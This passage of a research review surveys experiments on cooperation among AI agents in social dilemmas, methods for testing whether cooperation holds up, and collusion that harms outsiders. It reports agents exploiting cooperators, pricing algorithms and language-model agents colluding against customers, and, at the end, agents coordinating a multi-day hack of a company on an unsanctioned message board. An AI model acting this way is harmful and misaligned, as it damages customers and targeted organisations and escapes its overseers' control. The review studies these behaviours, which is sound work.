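| Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowest return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the objective was efficiency, the researcher model told the program writer to give some agents permanent cleaning jobs. The group did well, but the worst-off agent lost about 200 points. When the objective was to raise the lowest return any agent received, all four runs included an explicit way to share the cleaning. In three of them, agents took turns according to their number and the time. In the fourth, all the agents switched between cleaning and harvesting at the same time. None of the four efficiency runs included a similar way to share the work, although the researcher model's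 general instructions were the same.

Aiming for fairness barely reduced efficiency with Gemini but lowered it by 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gallego attributes this drop to Sonnet's difficulty programming complicated schedules. In Gathering, which has no unrewarded work to share, maximising efficiency alone produced equality scores above 0.94.

These results contrast with Jiang and Lu's, where agents trained to raise the lowest return any of them received did badly even on that measure. Those agents had to discover how to share by trial and error, while a language model can write a rota directly. But Gallego's agents all ran the same program, so none could decide to skip its turn, which is why he describes the task as a scheduling problem. If one agent belonged to another company and stopped cleaning, the others would keep following a fixed rota and working for its benefit.

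## Instructions and institutions for language-model agents

Developers often use models they can't retrain, but they can still influence how their agents treat each other. They can write instructions in the prompt about what an agent should consider or how it should behave. They can also set up institutions, which change the rules agents interact under, for example by letting them punish each other or by enforcing a contract. None of the experiments in this section changes a model's weights.

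### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent catches 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, but if each catches 15, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50. A group survives if its fish last 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

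Most of the 15 models, all now old, did not survive in any run. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Groups could fail and still score high on equality. Those based on Claude 3 Haiku had an average equality score of 0.91, even though they used up the resource in the first month of every run.

Piatti and colleagues then told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would shrink the next month. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "universalization" means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. The added sentence increased average survival by four months and each agent's total catch by 29 units.

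However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit for that month, which they otherwise had to work out. Models that calculated this limit more accurately in separate tests also survived longer in the simulation. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing the limit rather than from the moral question. Giving another group only the limit would help separate the two explanations.

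Conversation also helped, since agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by about 22% more. But an instruction affects only the agents that receive it. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into sustainable use before being joined by a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the equality score from 0.94 to 0.72.

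Newer models still struggle to manage shared resources when they have to discover the rules themselves. In Guo and colleagues' tests from October 2026, every team eventually depleted the shared orchard.

### Prompting for a social value orientation

McKee and colleagues gave small networks a target ratio between their own reward and others'. In October 2026, Saponara, Abels and colleagues wrote a similar orientation into language models' prompts in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They used the two-player Centipede Game, in which the player whose turn it is either takes most of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes the turn to the other player.

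| Turn | Player who decides | Payoffs if that player takes (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 |

If B passes on turn 6, both players get nothing in one version of the game and half the pot each in the other. A selfish B would take on turn 6 in either version. A selfish A who expects this would take on turn 5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so A would take on the first turn and the game would end with payoffs of only 30 and 10.

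The eight models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5 (9B and 27B), all with reasoning switched off. Without an orientation in the prompt, they played very differently. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal final split, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, consistently took from the third turn onwards. Upgrading a model can therefore make an agent less cooperative even when the prompt stays the same.

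Saponara and colleagues then showed each model a real person's answers to a questionnaire about dividing points with a stranger. They included the orientation calculated from those answers in the prompt and told the model to act accordingly. More generous orientations generally made the models less likely to take, but made taking slightly more likely on turn 6 of the version that could end with nothing. Taking is better for both players on that turn, so the models seem to have responded to their partner's payoff instead of just passing more often.

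The researchers wanted the models to imitate people, not to cooperate more. The orientations reduced the average gap between the models' choices and people's by 36% in the version with an equal ending and by 25% in the other. But in the second version, random choices would have matched people better than six of the eight models did.

The models didn't seem to have stable orientations of their own. When they answered the questionnaire themselves, reversing the order of the options changed their scores. GPT-5.4 appeared selfish when it chose for itself but generous when it predicted what a participant would choose. The scores didn't predict how the models played the game, so developers can't rely on such a questionnaire to find out how an agent will treat others.

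### Joining a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their own institution. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributes, and the other six gain about 1.37 between them.

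Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away, so a reward left the group's total unchanged, while a punishment reduced it by four. Sanctioning creates its own dilemma, because the whole group benefits from better behaviour but only the sanctioning agent spends tokens to encourage it.

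The prompts explained the rules without telling the agents what to aim for. The researchers ran the experiments between January and March 2025 and identified four types of behaviour:

| Model | Behaviour | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
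| DeepSeek-V3 | increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o1-mini | increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | no change | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | no change | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | unstable | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o1-preview | unstable | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93% of them were in the group with sanctions by the end. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

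The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that this ability can make models less cooperative. For example, o1-mini's output included the statement "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were each run only once. o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort, although nearly a third of its contributions at high effort were very low.

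### Selfish and altruistic models

Other reasoning models have behaved altruistically. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction is highest, at 1, when its block is half full, and falls faster as the block empties than as it gets more crowded.

Suppose one block has 20 residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.8, and another has 30, each with 0.9. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one raises its own satisfaction to 0.88 but lowers the total by 1.28, because everyone else in both blocks is worse off. An agent that moves the other way lowers its own satisfaction by 0.06 but raises the total by 1.32.

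Agents received a prompt to consider both their own satisfaction and the total. In some runs, they could also post and like anonymous messages on a public board. The first three columns of figures come from runs without the board.

| Model | Moves that helped the group but not the mover | Moves that hurt the group but not the mover | Share of the best possible total | Share with the message board |
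|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0% | 54.5% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "adaptive egoists" because they started out selfish but became more altruistic with the message board. They call the other three "altruistic optimizers". The first label doesn't fit o3-mini, which made no altruistic moves with or without the board. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so reasoning alone can't explain the selfish play of o1-mini and o3-mini.

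These types may partly reflect how each model interpreted the request to consider both goals. The test also can't show how the altruistic models would balance the total against an even division, because the highest total requires 25 residents in every block, which gives every agent the maximum satisfaction.

### One-shot dilemmas

The most systematic comparison of institutions comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and they count the two Gemini settings as separate models. The models played four dilemmas:

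| Game | Choices | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | give up 1 point so that the other player gets 2, or don't | 2 each | 1 each |
| Public goods | three players each keep 1 point or put it into a fund, which grows by half and is split equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Trust | one player decides whether to invest $4 more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns | $10 each | $4 each |
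| Traveler's Dilemma | two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5 | $5 each | $2 each |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other seller earns the lower price minus $2. If both charge $5, one can earn $6 by cutting its price to $4. The other then does better by charging $3, and so on down to $2. This game and Trust require more steps of reasoning than the other two games, where defecting is each player's best choice whatever the others do.

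When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games but about 20% in the public-goods game. Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, so any link between reasoning and selfishness in older models doesn't explain this result.

The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in these games. The result therefore shows how models pursue a selfish goal, but not how they would act without one. This still matters because a company might well tell its agent to get the best deal it can.

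### How each institution changes the best choice

Tewolde and colleagues then added institutions designed to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how each one works.

In the repeated version, the same players meet again, and each sees what happened in the last three rounds. After every round there is an 80% chance of another. Suppose one player cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A partner that always cooperates can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points in total. A partner that always defects gets 3 points in the first round and can expect 4 more, for a total of 7. Always cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting if the chance of another round is 50% or more.

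With reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's recent games, so a player who defects now may get less help later. An extended version also shows the recent games of the partner's earlier partners, so players can tell whether a defection was a justified response to someone else's defection. Players get no shared norm and must judge the records for themselves.

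With mediation, players can let a mediator that has published its plan decide for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player that delegates alone. The table shows one player's points.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
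| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates, so a selfish player has a reason to delegate even if it doesn't trust its partner.

Contracts work like the binding payments that Christoffersen and colleagues studied in trained agents. In this game, a payment of more than 1 point from a defector to a cooperator makes cooperating the better choice.

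The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model made a proposal and voted for every proposal it approved of. The players then decided whether to use the winner.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts. The result for repetition and extended reputation assumes that further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so only experiments can show which outcome the models will reach.

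### Which institutions worked

The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population where models that earned more became more common.

| Institution | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, extended records | 0.23 | not calculated |
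| Reputation, basic records | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection raised cooperation by changing the mix of models, not by teaching any of them to play better. It favoured models that used the institution well, but favoured defectors when there was no institution.

Reputation may have failed partly because many records began with a defection. In the first round of the public-goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time. Models then defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Longer records reduced cooperation too, though Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the way they presented these records may have caused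 some of the decline.

Contracts and mediation required less from most players, because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

Under contracts, the models scored high on average but divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Full cooperation gives the highest possible total in all four games, so a model can score above 1 only if others score below 1. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Contracts made cooperation profitable, but the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest and almost never mentioned inequality.

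Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders, as when sellers agree to keep prices high. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support this kind of collusion.

### What models choose as a fair division

A developer could ask a model directly for a fair division. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied which standards of fairness models apply when they allocate items that can't be split. In one of their examples, one person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25.

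| Standard | First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | C | A | 35, 35 |
| No envy | A | B | 45, 40 |
| Maximin | A | B and C | 45, 65 |
| Highest total | A and C | B | 80, 40 |

A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's items to their own. The equal division and the envy-free division in the table both leave an item unused.

Hosseini and Khanna tested four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) on ten problems from a 2007 experiment with people. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. They also gave the models lists of possible divisions to choose from. The table shows how often people and models chose a division that gave everyone exactly equal value.

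| Task | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a division of goods | 33% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Propose a division of goods and money | 55% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Choose from a list | not tested | over 60% | over 70% in all but one problem | under 2% | under 1% |

(The first two rows each describe one problem, and the last covers five.)

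The models' explanations suggest why the first two rows differ so much from the third. The models often gave goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total or an envy-free division but rarely an equal one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have preferred equality but failed to find an equal division. The other two models rejected an equal division even when it was on the list.

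Telling a model that it cared about equality had little effect. With that instruction, GPT-4o minimised inequality in about 17% of its answers, and the other models did so less often. Without a request for fairness, the models tended to maximise total value. Changing the order of the goods or the people also changed the models' answers. When a model was one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes sacrificed its own interests. People's answers did not change significantly when they were recipients.

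People didn't agree on a single standard either. Their most common type of answer across all ten problems, an equal division that met none of the other standards, made up only 12% of the total. The conditions differed slightly, since people answered all ten problems in one questionnaire while the models saw each problem separately.

For small problems like these, a developer could have an ordinary program list every possible division and calculate how well each one meets the chosen standard. The model would then only have to choose from the list or explain the result.

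### Choosing between instructions and institutions

Instructions are much easier to change than institutions. Piatti and colleagues only had to add one sentence to their agents' instructions, while a contract needs someone to verify what each agent did and make the payments. But a developer can't instruct other companies' agents, and one agent with different instructions can do a lot of damage, as the greedy newcomer in GovSim did. An institution can also influence agents from other companies, as long as they respond to its incentives and can't evade its rules.

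An institution's results still depend on wording, because a language model learns the rules from its prompt. They also depend on the model, since with the same mediation rules, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.87. A developer therefore has to test an institution again whenever the models change, just as with an instruction.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. A contract can make cooperation worthwhile for agents with selfish instructions, but it may not divide the gains evenly if the agents write it themselves. A designer who wants an even division could require one in the rules for acceptable contracts, or have a program calculate the payments.

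## Testing whether learned cooperation holds up

A group of agents can score well in training and fail once something changes, as Gallego's cleaning rota would if a newcomer refused to clean. Before relying on a group, a developer can run six tests, roughly in this order:

| Test | Failure it can reveal | How the failure appears in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the training with different random seeds | cooperation that depends on luck | a wide spread between runs, or a few runs near zero |
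| Record each agent's return and work | a good total that relies on one agent's sacrifice | a high average with a low minimum |
| Add unfamiliar partners | habits that work only with training partners | lower returns, even when the newcomers cooperate |
| Add a deliberate exploiter | cooperation that others can take advantage of | the exploiter earns more than it would by cooperating |
| Change the group size and payoffs | a response learned for one particular game | a smaller share of the possible gain |
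| Measure the effects on outsiders | gains at someone else's expense | outsiders do worse as the group does better |

### Repeated runs and individual outcomes

Training runs of the same system can differ because each uses a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as an agent's first moves. If eight out of ten runs earn 100 points and the other two earn nothing, the average is 80, which no run earned. Two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs in each bargaining game failed in this way. The spread can be large even when no run fails outright. In SocialJax's version of Cleanup, Guo and colleagues found that agents counting others' rewards at three-quarters weight averaged a return of 1,310, with a standard deviation of 410. A single run could plausibly have scored below 970, the average for group reward.

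Repeating runs takes a lot of computing time, and SocialJax helps mainly by reducing it. A billion training steps in a simple game like Coins take under three hours on one graphics processor. With the older Melting Pot software, they take about 150 or 1,300 hours on the same machine, depending on the training library.

SocialJax also measures behaviour directly, for instance by counting the water tiles that agents clean in Cleanup or the apples left in Harvest. These counts can be misleading on their own. On Harvest's open map, agents with a target angle of 90° left about 38 apples, while agents trained on group reward left 24. But the 90° agents had a return of only 255, compared with 420 for the others, because they left apples that the group could have eaten. Testers also need each agent's return to see how the agents divided the apples.

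### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, created a standard test of how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Developers can train their agents in a game however they like. Some of those agents then play the same game, without further training, with "background" agents they have never met. The researchers trained the background agents by rewarding particular behaviours, and sometimes combined these with simple rules. For example, one background agent in Cleanup cleans only if others are cleaning.

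There are three main types of test:

- In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority, and the question is whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are in the minority and may have to adapt to the strangers' conventions.
- In universalization mode, there are no strangers. Copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

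The main score is the average return of the tested agents. To compare scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescale it so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually one trained directly on the test scenario. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, the random agent earned 0.5 and the agent trained on that scenario earned 7.8. An agent that earned 6.2 would score (6.2 − 0.5)/(7.8 − 0.5), or 0.78.

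The next table shows average returns, before rescaling, for one learning algorithm, V-MPO. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players collect items that represent cooperating or defecting, then meet in pairs.

| Game and other players | Trained on own reward | Trained on group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Harvest, two greedy strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
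| Harvest, six greedy strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners only | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two defecting strangers | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, seven cooperating strangers | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Cleanup, training partners only | 0 | 188.6 |
| Cleanup, copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The agents trained on group reward did far better in all three games when they played with their training partners. In Harvest, two greedy strangers removed most of this advantage and six removed all of it. According to Leibo and colleagues, such drops happen because defectors can exploit these agents, which have only practised with cooperators.

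With seven cooperating strangers, the agent trained on group reward earned only 6.0, a third of what it earned with its training partners. Exploitation can't explain that drop, so the agent's success seems to have depended partly on the habits of its training partners.

The drop in Cleanup probably happens because the agents specialise. If every player is a copy of a cleaner, nobody eats the apples, while copies of a harvester don't do the cleaning that apples need to grow. The high group average in training hid how much the agents relied on having different roles. Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise fixed roles because a population that needs the right mix of specialists is fragile.

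A high Melting Pot score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent cooperates. The selfish agent earned 21.3 from the seven cooperators, and the test's designers describe exploiting them as rational. In another scenario, from the berry game described earlier, four agents that prefer red berries are placed among twelve that plant green ones. The four do best by accepting the green convention, so they score well by adapting to a norm that favours others.

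Agents trained on group reward did worse than selfish agents on average across all the games, but in Cleanup the group-reward agents were the only ones to do significantly better than random. Each algorithm had only one training run per game, so the individual numbers are uncertain.

### What the second version changed

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios and let players have different roles. The researchers trained each algorithm three times on each game. Group reward again did worse on average but better in several dilemmas, including Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

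The ranking of the three algorithms changed completely, and the simplest, which had come last in 2021, now came first. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they gave it a component for handling rewards of different sizes, which V-MPO already had. A small difference in implementation can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

They also found that rescaled scores can be badly wrong. In Coins, the random agent loses so many points that every other agent appears to do well, even though none learned to cooperate. The researchers noticed this by watching the agents play.

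Agapiou and colleagues present their scores as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve, not as the best possible results. SocialJax has newer results for many of the same games, but mainly for agents playing with their training partners, so they don't replace the tests with strangers. Using Melting Pot's games doesn't by itself test cooperation with strangers either. For example, *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and evaluated agents on four of the games but left out the test scenarios.

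### The Concordia contest for language models

A 2024 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested language-model agents in a similar way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and wrote the code around it, which could manage an agent's memory or prompt the model to consider particular things before acting.

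The agents played characters in written stories. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and faced dilemmas on a reality show. One language model ran each story, and a scoring model turned the outcome into points, so errors by either could affect the results. Teams practised on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones.

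The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The top five agents and the baseline then played each other. Smith and colleagues ranked them by Elo, a rating system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses.

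| Agent's rank in the first stage | First-stage rating | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1588 | 1433 |
| 2 | 1577 | 1538 |
| 3 | 1566 | 1476 |
| 4 | 1564 | 1561 |
| 5 | 1562 | 1533 |
| 16 (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that had been leading finished last, below the baseline, and the one that had been fourth won. According to its developer, the winner looked for common ground with the other players while also considering its own expected profit. Under three other ranking methods, the same agent won but the former leader came fourth. Some reshuffling was likely anyway, because only 26 points separated the top five. On the standard Elo scale, an agent with a 26-point lead should win about 54% of the time.

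Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so Smith and colleagues suspect that some entries were fitted too closely to those scenarios. They don't treat the test scores as a limit on what language models can do. Much stronger models have since replaced Gemma 2 9B, so 0.426 isn't a useful estimate for today's agents. Newer models still fail related tests, including the orchard game in *OpenSocialJax* in October 2026.

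### Adding one exploiter

A group can earn the highest possible total and share it equally, yet still be easy to exploit. Suppose two groups of four agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, and each agent plays ten rounds with every other member of its group. Agents in the first group always cooperate, while agents in the second play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Without an exploiter, both groups get the same scores, because every agent earns 3 points in each of its 30 rounds.

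The tester then replaces one agent in each group with one that always defects. The equality scores use the *N* − 1 version of the Gini coefficient.

| Group | Each original agent | Replaced or new agent | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, no exploiter | 90 | 90 | 360 | 1 |
| Always cooperate, one exploiter | 70 | 150 | 360 | 0.78 |
| Tit-for-tat, one exploiter | 79 | 69 | 306 | 0.97 |

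An unconditional cooperator still earns 60 points from the other two cooperators but only 10 from the exploiter. A tit-for-tat player loses the first round to the exploiter and then defects, so it earns 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 points from that match.

The total is misleading here because it stays at 360 for the group that the exploiter takes advantage of and falls for the group that defends itself. The clearest sign of failure is that the exploiter earns 150 points from the unconditional cooperators, when it would have earned 90 by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, exploitation earns only 69 points, so an agent that learns from its rewards would have a reason to cooperate.

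Testing a group against an exploiter that always defects is only a first check, because a smarter one might cooperate until the last round or lie convincingly. A tester can look for such weaknesses by freezing the group and training a selfish newcomer against it, as Piche and colleagues did with their Advantage Alignment agents.

One defector is enough to ruin Harvest's open map, but Guo and colleagues found that it took more than one to ruin a version with two separate rooms. A lone defector that had stripped one room had to find the entrance to the other before it could do more damage.

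### Changing the group size and payoffs

When the payoffs change, agents can score more points even though they cooperate less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual defection gives 2 points and mutual cooperation gives 3, so an average of 2.5 is half of the possible gain. If the tester multiplies every payoff by ten and the average rises to 22, the agents get only (22 − 20)/(30 − 20), or a fifth, of it. LIO's agents had this kind of problem when Altmann and colleagues rescaled the rewards.

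Changing the size of a group can also change the incentives. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public-goods game, a player in a group of seven gets back 0.23 of each token it contributes, but in a group of two it would get back 0.80. Because players in a pair would lose much less by contributing, testing agents in pairs could make them seem more cooperative than they would be in a larger group.

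For language models, renaming or reordering the actions is another cheap check, and one that Tennant and colleagues' models failed.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

All the measures so far can improve while other people or agents suffer. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest recording the background agents' returns too. On average, background agents earned more alongside agents trained on group reward, usually without their returns becoming less equal. In Chicken, their returns rose a great deal but became slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent could find a cooperator to exploit.

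Leibo and colleagues count a negative return as zero because negative returns can produce nonsensical equality scores. But this also hides harm, because a stranger that loses 50 points looks the same as one that earns nothing. A tester should report strangers' losses separately.

People outside the game may have no recorded return. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $6 to supply. Each day, 100 customers are willing to pay up to $10 for it. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal.

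| Price at both shops | Each shop's daily profit | Equality between shops | Customers' total saving below $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $50 | 1 | $300 |
| $10 | $200 | 1 | $0 |

For the shops, keeping the price at $10 is cooperation in a social dilemma. Either shop could cut its price to $9, attract all the customers and earn $300, but repeated cuts would bring the price down towards cost. If both keep the price at $10, their total profit quadruples and is still split equally, but the entire gain comes from the customers.

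Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated price competition between sellers that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held with different numbers of sellers, unequal costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty.

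This behaviour would do well in the earlier tests because it makes exploitation unprofitable, as tit-for-tat does, and persists when group size and payoffs change. These features make cooperation among the sellers reliable, so their customers pay high prices for longer.

Pricing algorithms may charge high prices because they are colluding or because they have failed to learn to compete. To help distinguish the two, a tester can force one seller to cut its price and watch the others. If they punish the cut by temporarily lowering their own prices, then return to high prices, that is much stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone.

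Pricing agents based on language models can collude without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that such agents quickly reached prices and profits above competitive levels, partly to avoid starting a price war. Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. The same problem appeared in auctions. A company could therefore cause collusion by accident, and checking its prompt for an explicit instruction to collude would not be enough to rule it out.

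Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and the total supply of each good determined its price. The agents tended to divide the goods between them. A tester who checks only whether sellers charge the same price could miss this, so the test should also record who sells what and how much customers pay.

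Harmful coordination has also happened outside simulated markets. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported for the AI evaluation organisation METR on a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt's summary, OpenAI's agents coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board used by about 1,200 agents.
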